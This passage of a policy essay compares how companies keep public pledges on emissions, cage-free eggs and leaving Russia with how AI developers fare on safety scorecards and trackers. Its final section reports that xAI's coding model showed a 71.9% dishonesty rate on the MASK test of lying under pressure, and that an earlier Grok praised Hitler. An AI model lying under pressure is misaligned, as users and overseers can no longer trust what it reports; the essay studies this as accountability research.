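King and Lenox found that companies that joined Responsible Care late differed little from existing members and were not especially heavy polluters. Their emissions did not change significantly after they joined, even though their peers could now embarrass them in meetings. Few companies joined late, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, but the result is a reason to doubt that signing changes much, even when the late joiners are not unusually bad companies.

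A better test would compare late signers that campaigners had named with late signers they had not named, and measure what both groups were doing before they signed. None of these programmes has been tested this way. A similar test for AI would require a record of each company's safety testing from before the pledge.

An earlier version of *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* warns that late joiners who cooperate only symbolically may endanger the whole programme. Companies that do the promised work lose some of the credit for it if outsiders can't tell them from companies that don't, and they may decide it isn't worth the expense. A campaign can reduce this risk by asking a holdout for something specific along with its signature, such as the results of a particular safety test by a fixed date.

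## Records of corporate promises: climate targets, cage-free eggs and leaving Russia

A promise to do something specific by a fixed date is easier to check than a promise to behave responsibly. Companies in other industries have made thousands of fairly specific promises, including targets to cut emissions by 2020, pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and announcements about leaving Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Outsiders can now look up whether the companies followed through. Companies were not named at random, so these records are better evidence of whether companies keep promises than of how much naming contributes.

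### Emissions targets that few people followed up

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had told CDP they would cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their target and 88 (8.5%) reported missing it. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on the target without disclosing the result. Finnair is an example. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements did not mention its 2020 target when that year arrived, and it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

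Jiang and colleagues calculated that 63% of the companies that had dropped a target for their total emissions would have missed it, though a company may also drop a target because it has adopted a stricter one. If that rate holds for all 320, about 200 would have failed, bringing the total number of failures to about 290, more than three times what companies reported. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them.

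The media covered three of the 88 reported failures (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear), none of the disappearances and 48 of the successes. All twelve companies that had issued press releases about meeting their targets got coverage.

Companies seem to have gotten credit for announcing climate targets but faced little penalty for missing them. Jiang and colleagues found that announcing a target improved a company's environmental ratings and the tone of its media coverage, though it didn't significantly move the share price. When companies missed their targets, the study found no significant reaction in share prices and no significant drop in ratings or in the tone of coverage.

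FedEx and Kraft Heinz may be exceptions. Their shares did 4.2% and 5.8% worse than expected over the twelve trading days after headlines about their missed targets. Two cases are weak evidence, because other news could have moved the shares. All three companies in the news had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found 78 such reports from companies that failed, of which 26 admitted it and 52 did not. A company that admitted failure had about a 12% chance of bad press, while one that did not had almost none. If bad press costs a $10 billion company 5% of its value, admitting failure has an expected cost of about $58 million.

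In the three-option model, b may be large here, but p is close to zero unless the company reveals its own failure. An AI watchdog can avoid rewarding silence by counting an unreported outcome as a failure.

Investors may not want companies to keep these promises. In a larger follow-up, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.24% over five days. They fell further when the promise was more believable, for example because an outside firm had checked the company's emissions data. Companies with larger falls went on to cut their emissions more, relative to their size. Investors apparently expected these companies to keep their promises and disliked the expense. If shareholders see an AI safety pledge the same way, some will be relieved when a company breaks it.

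Among companies whose shares fell, only those that linked executives' pay to environmental or social goals made significant cuts. These companies may have been more serious from the start, but campaigners could still reasonably ask AI companies to link executives' pay to safety promises.

### A public label for lapsed climate commitments

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is a nonprofit that checks whether companies' climate targets are consistent with the Paris Agreement. Once a company commits to setting a target, it has two years to submit one. The initiative used to delete companies from its website if they missed this deadline. S&P Global reported that in November 2022 the initiative announced it would keep them there with the label "commitment removed". This prevents commitments from disappearing quietly, as many of the 2020 targets did.

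RECCESSARY's *Hundreds of firms drop SBTi net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* counted 239 companies with the label, including Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart. Many probably struggled with "Scope 3" emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers and are hard for the company to control.

Microsoft replied in *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* (Microsoft, 2024) that its goals had not changed and that it still had a shorter-term target approved by the initiative. This is fair, because the label shows only that a company did not submit a particular target in time. Other companies looked for different standards. According to RECCESSARY's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice*, the French retailer Carrefour had another organisation validate its targets, although its net-zero commitment leaves out supply-chain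 emissions and might not pass the SBTi's review. Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart were waiting to see how the initiative would revise its rules.

An AI company can also respond to criticism over one pledge by signing an easier one, so a watchdog should keep asking about the original.

The scrutiny that came with the label does not seem to have caused a general retreat from signing. About 3,200 companies had approved targets soon after the label took effect, and Toktay, Shubham and colleagues (2024) put the number at over 6,600 by November 2024. It might have grown even faster without the label.

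### How a cage-free campaign works

Animal welfare groups have put far more effort into following up individual promises than climate campaigners have. Between about 2015 and 2018, they got most of the largest food companies in the United States and Europe to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and they have since run similar campaigns elsewhere.

A campaign usually starts with a private request for a specific policy, such as buying only cage-free eggs by 2025. If the company refuses or ignores the request, the campaigners set a deadline for a reply and warn that they will go public. They then name the company in petitions, advertisements and social media posts. If that fails, they protest outside its restaurants or offices and contact its executives and business partners. They stop when the company signs. Some groups specialise in this pressure, while friendlier ones help companies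 find suppliers.

The campaigners also track what companies do after they pledge. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection groups, publishes an annual report that divides companies into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs", according to Food Industry Network's *Majority of companies reach 2025 cage-free goals*. A company that signs to end a protest can therefore expect the campaigners to return if it does nothing.

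Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, worked on corporate campaigns at The Humane League, one of the main cage-free groups, before campaigning on AI.

### Fulfilment rates, state laws and egg prices

Companies have kept 92% of the cage-free pledges that fell due by 2024, up from 89% in the previous year's report, according to Sarfas in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, on The Humane League's website. That is much higher than the 61% of companies that met their 2020 emissions targets. But the 92% figure comes from the campaigners, and it measures the share of companies instead of the share of eggs. If nine cafés keep their pledges and a supermarket that buys 90% of the group's eggs does not, the fulfilment rate is 90% but only 10% of the eggs are cage-free.

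Some pledges also count as fulfilled while the company still uses eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, for reaching 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. In Asia, only 62% of its eggs were physically cage-free, and the company used egg credits to help cover the rest. A credit pays a farmer to produce cage-free eggs that somebody else may eat. Hens still benefit, and the company disclosed the credits, but a customer might not realize that the 100% includes them.

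Counts of hens are a better measure of conduct. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) reports that 48% of American laying hens are now cage-free, up from 10% a decade ago. Campaigns are not the only possible cause of this change. The research group Faunalytics warns in *Tactics In Practice* that new laws may explain some of the pledges. The European Union banned the smallest cages from 2012, and 11 American states have passed laws against producing or selling eggs from caged hens.

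By a rough calculation, the state laws could explain most of the increase. Those 11 states have about 30% of the American population. If every egg sold there were cage-free and the rest of the country had stayed at 10%, the national share would be 37%. The other 11 percentage points would need another explanation, such as the pledges or a change in shoppers' tastes. This probably overstates the laws' effect, because Ohio's applies only to new farms. But the laws may also have raised the share in other states, because some farmers and food companies may have found it simpler to go cage-free everywhere than to run two supply chains.

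The laws are a weaker explanation for why companies signed pledges, since most of the big American companies signed before the strictest state laws took effect, though some may have expected those laws. Many of the same groups also campaigned for the laws, so the two causes are not fully separate.

Bird flu, which has killed tens of millions of American hens since 2022, also makes it harder to judge the pledges' effect. When it hits caged flocks hardest, ordinary eggs can cost as much as cage-free ones, so keeping a pledge costs a buyer nothing extra. Companies can also use an outbreak in cage-free flocks as an excuse for missing their deadlines. A good test would compare the eggs bought by companies with and without pledges in the same state and year, but companies without pledges have little reason to publish those figures.

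### Yale's grades for companies in Russia

Within two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, researchers at the Yale School of Management published a list of companies that had withdrawn from Russia or remained there. Yale University's *Russia* (2022) describes how, by April 2022, they were tracking over 1,000 companies and grading them from A to F. The grades were A for a clean break, B for suspending nearly all business, C for partly reducing it, D for pausing new investment, and F for continuing business as usual.

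The graders relied mainly on companies' public statements. Sonnenfeld, Mylovanov and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Russian Business Retreat* that they refused private assurances because a company could later deny them. A vague public statement was not always enough. International Paper announced in March 2022 that it would "explore strategic options" for its Russian joint venture, but it kept its F grade because it made no visible progress. It arranged a sale in January 2023.

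By then, the Yale team was counting more than 1,000 companies that had announced they would leave Russia or suspend operations there. Evenett and Pisani (2023), in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, counted completed sales instead and found that only 8.5% of companies from the EU and the G7 had sold at least one Russian subsidiary by the end of November 2022. That is about 120 of the 1,404 companies, which had 2,405 Russian subsidiaries between them (University of St.Gallen, 2023).

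Sonnenfeld and colleagues replied that many of the 1,404 were not Western companies, but Russian businesses such as Yandex and hundreds of individual people. They were defending their own list, but the objection is serious because they identified specific entries. Even if half the entries were wrong and none of those had sold anything, the rate would rise only to 17%. Most of the disagreement arises because Yale counted announcements and suspensions, while Evenett and Pisani counted sales, which can take years.

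Later counts also vary with the companies included. The KSE Institute in Kyiv, whose researchers worked with the Yale team, reports in *565 international companies have fully exited Russia* (2026) that 13% of the companies in its database had left completely by July 2026. Another 32% had suspended operations or announced plans to leave, and 55% remained. The rate was higher among larger companies. The Kyiv Independent's *62% of foreign companies from 'unfriendly' states exit Russia amid war* cites an audit, first reported by a pro-Kremlin outlet, of just over 300 companies from countries that Russia considers hostile. Of these, 183 had left by the end of 2024.

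Companies also leave countries in peacetime. Penn State's *Zhu Publishes Article in APSR* summarises a study by Rachel Wellhausen and Boliang Zhu, which found that about a third of foreign-owned businesses in Russia closed or changed owners within 18 months of the invasion. About a quarter had done so in the year before it, and at that pace roughly 35% would have gone in 18 months without a war. Most of these businesses were small, so the study is weak evidence about companies like McDonald's or BP. Still, it is a reason not to attribute every departure to the war, and even less to a public list of holdouts.

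### Whether the list made companies leave

Wellhausen and Zhu found that businesses on public lists, including Yale's, were less likely to leave Russia than others, even after adjusting for size and industry. The lists may not have caused this, because their compilers chose prominent companies, which may have been harder to persuade for other reasons. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the lists caused a mass departure. Businesses in industries that advertise heavily to consumers were more likely to leave, which suggests that companies worried about losing customers.

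Kanchanasakdichai, Liaukonytė and Žaldokas (2026), in *Geopolitical Pressure, Consumer Demand, and Corporate Responses*, looked for such losses in American card payments. After the list came out, spending at companies that Yale had marked as remaining in Russia fell by about 12% compared with similar brands. But there were only ten such companies, and the drop disappeared when the researchers gave each company equal weight. Supermarket scanner data showed no sign of a boycott. Companies that attracted unusual attention on Twitter when the list came out tended to leave sooner, but critics may have focused on companies that already looked likely to give in.

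Investors' reactions may have mattered too. *Divesting under Pressure* (Balyuk and Fedyk, 2023) found that American companies' shares tended to do badly just before the companies announced they were leaving Russia, and that the decline stopped on the day of the announcement. After size and industry, this decline was the best predictor of which companies would leave. Companies with a larger share of their operations in Russia were more likely to stay.

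The last finding weakens the argument of *It Pays For Companies To Leave Russia* (Sonnenfeld 2022). Sonnenfeld's team calculated that companies' shares performed 1–2% better in the month after the invasion for each step up in letter grade. But a company with little business in Russia could leave cheaply and had less to lose from the war, so its shares might have done better whatever it decided. The team reported that a company's exposure to Russia played no role in its decision, which conflicts with Balyuk and Fedyk's result.

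Announcing a withdrawal may also have relieved the pressure to leave Russia. Kanchanasakdichai and colleagues found that companies whose shares did well after they announced a withdrawal were slower to carry it out. They suggest that companies were testing whether an announcement would be enough. AI companies could treat safety pledges the same way, and critics who praise a company too warmly for signing may make it less likely to follow through.

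Leaving Russia also became harder. The Kennan Institute's *To Leave or Not to Leave* (2026) describes how Russian officials undermined the exodus with regulations. Companies from countries Russia considered hostile began to need government approval to sell, and had to accept a price at least 50% below market value. Russia.Post counts 202 exit deals in 2022 but only 23 in 2025. Some companies that failed to leave in 2022 may have sincerely meant to.

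### Visibility, customers, checking and cost

The table compares the three records on four features that could affect whether companies keep their promises.

| | Emissions targets for 2020 | Cage-free eggs | Leaving Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the promised act | Low, since outsiders rely on the company's own figures | Moderate, since purchases are private but suppliers know about them | High for closing shops, lower for selling a subsidiary |
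| Whether customers can switch | Often, but few know about the target | Easily, between shops or restaurants | Easily for burgers and clothes, less so for industrial goods |
| Checking at the deadline | Almost none | Annual reports by campaigners | Daily tracking, but often no deadline |
| Cost of keeping the promise | Varies widely | Moderate and fairly predictable | Often very high |
| Result | 61% met | 92% kept, by campaigners' count | 13% of tracked companies had fully left by July 2026 |

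Many of the companies in the KSE Institute's database never promised to leave Russia, so the results are not directly comparable. Of the companies that had left, suspended operations or announced plans to leave, 29% had left completely.

Checking probably explains part of why companies kept cage-free egg pledges more often than emissions targets. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more media coverage of their emissions were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. But going cage-free is also a simpler promise, and campaigners could choose companies they expected to win over. The Russian record suggests that checking has limits. Many companies stayed despite unusually close scrutiny, especially those with the most to lose. BP wrote off $24.4 billion when it decided to give up its stake in the oil company Rosneft, far more than any food company would pay to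 switch to cage-free eggs.

Publishing a safety report is more like buying cage-free eggs, which a restaurant chain can do knowing roughly how much they will add to its costs. Delaying a model is more like selling a factory in Russia. An AI company may fear that a three-month delay would lose it the lead for good, and campaigns over eggs have never had to overcome a fear like that. Competition does give campaigners some leverage, because losing a few good engineers or a large customer would hurt a company in a close race. Campaigners would still do better to start with requests whose cost the company can estimate.

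## What AI safety scorecards and trackers have measured

Groups that grade AI companies have to rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves. Since 2023 they have checked signers against the text of their pledges, counted safety frameworks and assigned letter grades. Their results are probably the best evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises, but they cover the companies' documents much more than their conduct.

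### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of a single AI pledge. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched what the 16 signers had published by 31 December 2024 for evidence of each. Two of the team independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. Two people guessing would have agreed about half the time, so 76% is only moderate agreement. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording, because it is hard to decide, for example, whether a company is "advancing privacy".

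OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 54%, according to the paper's abstract.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their weights, since companies have good reason not to publish security details that could help attackers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

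The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but it is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full marks to the half of the companies that made no models that produce audio or images. Full marks were worth four of the 30 points, as many as Apple earned in total. Every company also got a point for having a forum for sharing information, because all 16 had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

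The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices already fitted the commitments better, and the scores support this. Six of the seven early signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it was scored, so the comparison is imperfect, but being a large frontier developer seems to matter more than signing two months early.

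The study scored only companies that had signed, so it cannot show what signing changed. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they had to do that anyway to sell them. A better study would also score non-signers such as Mistral on the same indicators, and score both groups again using only documents from before the pledge. If the signers' scores rose from 35% to 54% while the non-signers' rose from 35% to 50%, the pledge would explain only about 4 of the signers' 19 points.

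### Which companies published a safety framework

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The same twelve were on the list in March 2025, a month after the deadline.

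Of the 20 signers, six had still not published a framework in December: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two others, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that METR did not count. Samsung's framework, for example, covers AI that runs on its devices.

More recent information covers only some of the missing companies. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard, still found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai) and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

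Being listed as missing therefore did not get any of these companies to publish between March and December 2025. They were probably the companies that cared least about being listed, like the tax debtors who stayed on public lists.

The twelve frameworks also differ in content. METR checked each for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and explain how the company may change its policy, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and only eight specify when the company would stop developing a model. Six contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

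Companies did much worse when graders assessed quality instead of just counting published frameworks. The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker graded the original 16 signers in February 2025, just after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. They included Meta and xAI, which are both on METR's list of companies that have published frameworks, so a company can publish a framework and still break the pledge.

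*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with an ideal and with one another. The median framework scores about 18%. A company that copied the best practices already in use at its competitors would score 54%, which suggests that the grades aren't low only because the graders expect too much. According to the study, many of the commitments are also too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them.

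Counting how many companies have published frameworks misses changes that weaken them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. Version 3.0, from February 2026, weakened the promise to pause, but Anthropic still counts as a company with a published framework. A tracker that recorded each promise separately, with the date a company changed or removed it, would show this change.

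### Falling grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. For each edition of its index, its staff collect evidence about each company from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks, and a survey. Outside experts then grade each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Each expert decides how to weigh the evidence within an area. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six results into an overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

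The table combines scores from three editions, beginning with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change since winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
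| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 | |

Between the last two editions, scores fell for seven of the eight companies graded in both, and only Meta's rose. This is weak evidence that the industry's safety practices are getting worse, because six of the seven companies graded in both Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 improved over that year. The three leaders' scores have hardly changed since the winter. xAI is the only company whose score fell in both comparisons, so its decline is the most convincing.

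DeepSeek's score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* nearly tripled in the winter 2025 edition and then lost most of that gain, probably more because of the grading than because of changes at DeepSeek. Reviewers for the winter edition praised Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content. They may have given less credit for this in the next edition.

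Changes to the index make the comparison harder. The Summer 2026 edition added two indicators, on how companies respond to major safety incidents and on military use of their AI, bringing the total to 37. Both are in the current harms area, but they don't explain most of the falls. Four companies' grades for current harms rose from the winter edition, and only Meta's and DeepSeek's fell. Anthropic and OpenAI instead fell from a B to a C+ in risk assessment, where the indicators had not changed.

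The change in reviewers matters more. Two of the eight winter reviewers left and one new one joined, so six of the seven summer reviewers had graded before. If all seven graded everything and the newcomer graded one full letter lower than the other six, every company's score would drop by 0.14, which is more than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Alibaba Cloud lost. In practice, not every reviewer grades every area, so one harsh reviewer could have a larger effect in some areas and none in others. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it could still publish the average change among the six reviewers who took part both times, which would show whether the companies or the panel had changed.

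### Who answered the survey, and who objected

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai answered the institute's survey in both editions. xAI answered in the winter but not in the summer, and Meta did the reverse. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer either time, and Mistral did not answer in the first edition that included it.

Meta, the only company that started answering the survey, was also the only one whose score rose, while xAI, which stopped answering, had the second-largest fall. The index's design partly explains this, because answering the survey is one of its indicators and the answers give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, while xAI's fell from C to D. But the survey responses don't account for all of the change. Meta also published a more detailed safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute found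 no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and noted that more than half of the companies had taken part, compared with little or no interest at first. Tegmark is well placed to hear about such discussions, but has an obvious stake in the index's success and gave no example of a decision it had changed. The number of companies that answered also stayed at five across the last two editions. Answering the survey suggests that a company cares about its grade, but not necessarily enough to delay a model.

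Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It argued that its customers decide how to adapt its models and can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because one indicator covers whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights.

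But open weights don't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do at Seoul, or a policy to protect whistleblowers. DeepSeek and Alibaba have also released open-weight models, and both scored higher than Mistral. The controls that a responsible customer adds also don't protect against somebody who downloads the model to misuse it.

A more general concern is that the graders share a point of view. As Axios notes, the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers are prominent advocates of the same cause. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could reasonably reject the ban and still test its models carefully. This is only one of 37 indicators, but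 a company that wants to dismiss its grade can point to it.

### Three editions of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, scores developers of large general-purpose models only on what they disclose. It covers 100 kinds of information, some about safety and others about subjects such as training data, energy use and the pay of people who label data.

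| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies wrote |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies' reports, and the researchers' search for the other six |

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) found that companies disclosed, on average, 62% of the information the researchers sought about model capabilities, but only 24% of the information sought about risks.

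The rise in 2024 is some of the best evidence that graders can get information out of AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in the 2024 edition. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half of their points from new disclosures. None of the three signed the White House or Seoul commitments, so a direct request from graders can produce disclosures without a pledge.

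Some of the new information was easy to provide, though. Several companies gained points by explaining that they did not use human labour to create training data. The rise also overstates how much more open companies became on their own initiative, because the researchers had started asking companies for reports and counting what they disclosed in them.

The average then dropped by 17 points in 2025. About half of this drop came from adding DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which were scored for the first time and averaged only 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.

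Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also made several indicators harder to satisfy and added new ones on subjects such as how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. A company that disclosed the same information as in 2024 could therefore get a lower score. The researchers could measure this effect by also scoring a few companies' 2025 disclosures on the old indicators.

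Still, some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions used or produced in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Harder criteria also do not explain the largest falls well, because Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while Amazon lost 2 and Anthropic 5 under the same criteria. IBM and Writer improved, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition.

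The share of companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% of those asked in 2024 to 30% in 2025. These figures somewhat overstate the decline, because the researchers approached 23 companies in 2025, including some that had never taken part. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven kept writing their own reports, while Anthropic and Mistral stopped. Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so a company's score partly reflects how much effort it puts into taking part.

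The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ended up in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an especially low ranking but gain little from a high one. This explanation fits the laboratory games in which exposing only the lowest givers worked about as well as exposing everyone, and it implies that a scorecard may lift the worst companies only to a mediocre level. However, among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025. If they wanted to avoid the bottom group, that apparently did not stop them from falling a long way while staying above it.

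### Investors who asked for AI principles

In 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies on their contribution to social and environmental goals, brought together a group of investors to press technology companies that had published no principles for the ethical use of AI to publish some. By the Alliance's counts, roughly a fifth of the 200 technology companies it follows had published such principles by early 2023, and more than a third by late 2024.

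The investors may deserve some of the credit, but their campaign began shortly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Over the next two years, customers, employees and regulators started asking companies about AI, and many companies would have written principles without hearing from an investor. A randomised test like the one CDP could run with its letters would help separate the campaign's effect from these other pressures.

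Even if the investors caused the whole increase, it would be only an increase in documents. A statement of principles usually requires less of a company than a safety framework does, because the company can promise that its AI will be fair and accountable without naming a test, a threshold or a date.

### What a better score requires

A company can do well on one of these scorecards and badly on another. IBM has the highest transparency score ever recorded, yet METR does not count it among the companies with a framework for severe risks. OpenAI came first among the White House signers but second to last among the six companies that the transparency index has followed since 2023. The results are compatible because the graders asked about different things, but a company can cite whichever score is better, as with sustainability ratings.

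Most of the scores rise when a company publishes more. The Future of Life Institute advises companies on how to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". If a company can raise its score with modest effort, the rise is weak evidence that it has sacrificed anything. The advice is still sensible if the aim is to get companies to start acting, and some of the recommendations, such as restoring a promise to pause, could require large sacrifices to honour.

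The AI Safety Index measures conduct to some extent. Its grade for current harms, one of six areas, draws on benchmarks that test how models behave, such as whether they refuse dangerous requests, and on reports of serious incidents. For other areas, the Future of Life Institute says it must assume companies' official reports are truthful, and it cannot assess how much they invest in protecting model weights.

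Graders could measure a company's conduct more directly by asking people outside it, which would also make it harder for the company to raise a low score by writing a better document. Outside testers could report how many days they had with a model before its release, which tests they wanted to run but could not, and whether the company changed anything afterwards. Testers who depend on a company for access might be reluctant to criticise it, so pledges should ask companies to let testers publish these facts.

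### Scorecards that depend on a few people

Some of the trackers have already stopped updating. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman that rated AI companies on their efforts to avert catastrophic risks, last changed on 15 September 2025. AI Safety Claims, his website examining companies' arguments that their models were safe, had stopped two weeks earlier. The Future of Life Institute had used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' published safety research for its AI Safety Index, so it had to add the newer research itself.

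The academic scorecards are not much more likely to last. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year, and two of the team's leaders, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, were also two of the four people who wrote the White House study. Klyman went to work for Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised its scores. Such moves are common in a small field and need not cause bias, but each one can remove someone who knows how to produce a scorecard.

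Wang and colleagues describe their study as a one-off, so a signer that scored badly has no next edition to worry about. The Vancouver students were in a similar position after their last exposure. Funders who want scorecards to influence companies should therefore consider paying for several editions in advance and announcing the dates. They should also ask the graders to keep some indicators and reviewers the same across editions, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the companies have improved.

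## What AI companies did after being named

Scorecards show what companies had published by a given date, but not whether criticism made them publish it. A single company's history can help a little, because it shows how quickly a response followed the criticism. Most of these histories come from journalists and campaigners, who rarely hear about a company that fixes a lapse after a private email. This makes the histories a poor basis for estimating how often naming works, though they show fairly well how companies respond when caught publicly.

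### xAI and the limit it broke within about a week

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025, when the Seoul promises fell due. The draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an analysis for The Midas Project. xAI said it would finish the framework within three months, then missed its own deadline of 10 May. The Midas Project drew attention to this a few days later.

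In July, xAI released its new model, Grok 4, without a model card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Samuel Marks, a researcher at rival company Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but did not give the results.

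xAI responded much faster to another embarrassment that month. An earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, and when it found related problems in Grok 4 it changed the model's instructions and published the changes. Anyone using X could see what Grok was posting, whereas hardly anyone outside the field would notice a missing model card.

On 20 August 2025 xAI published a full framework. Its model card for Grok 4 carries the same date, six weeks after the model's release. European law explains the timing at least as well as public criticism does. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and two days earlier xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires a safety framework. xAI had missed the February and May deadlines, when it faced only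 critics, but published the framework within three weeks of the legal duties taking effect.

The framework was more specific than most. In it, xAI (2025) promised to keep its models' dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. This is a generous limit, but about a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model whose dishonesty rate on the test had been 71.9%.

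xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. The defence has some merit, because a programmer who wants a bug fixed may not care much how the model answers loaded questions. But xAI had made the limit a condition of "system deployment" and had written no exception for coding models beside it. It could easily have added one a week earlier. Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when the model acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

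AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website, spotted the breach, and The Information reported it at the end of September 2025. Stein-Perlman accused xAI of trying to violate the policy "quietly". xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which had a dishonesty rate of 49%. xAI may have been responding to the criticism, but a score so close to the limit is weak evidence of that. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the score by about three points in either direction.

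Critics could show that xAI had broken its limit only because the limit was a number. They could not have done so if xAI had promised "an acceptable level of honesty." When the Seoul deadline arrived, Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, wrote that the frameworks differed mostly in how vague they could be while claiming to manage risks. If watchdogs name only the companies that break precise limits, they will encourage companies to write vaguer ones. Graders can reduce this problem by marking a vague limit at least as harshly as a broken one.

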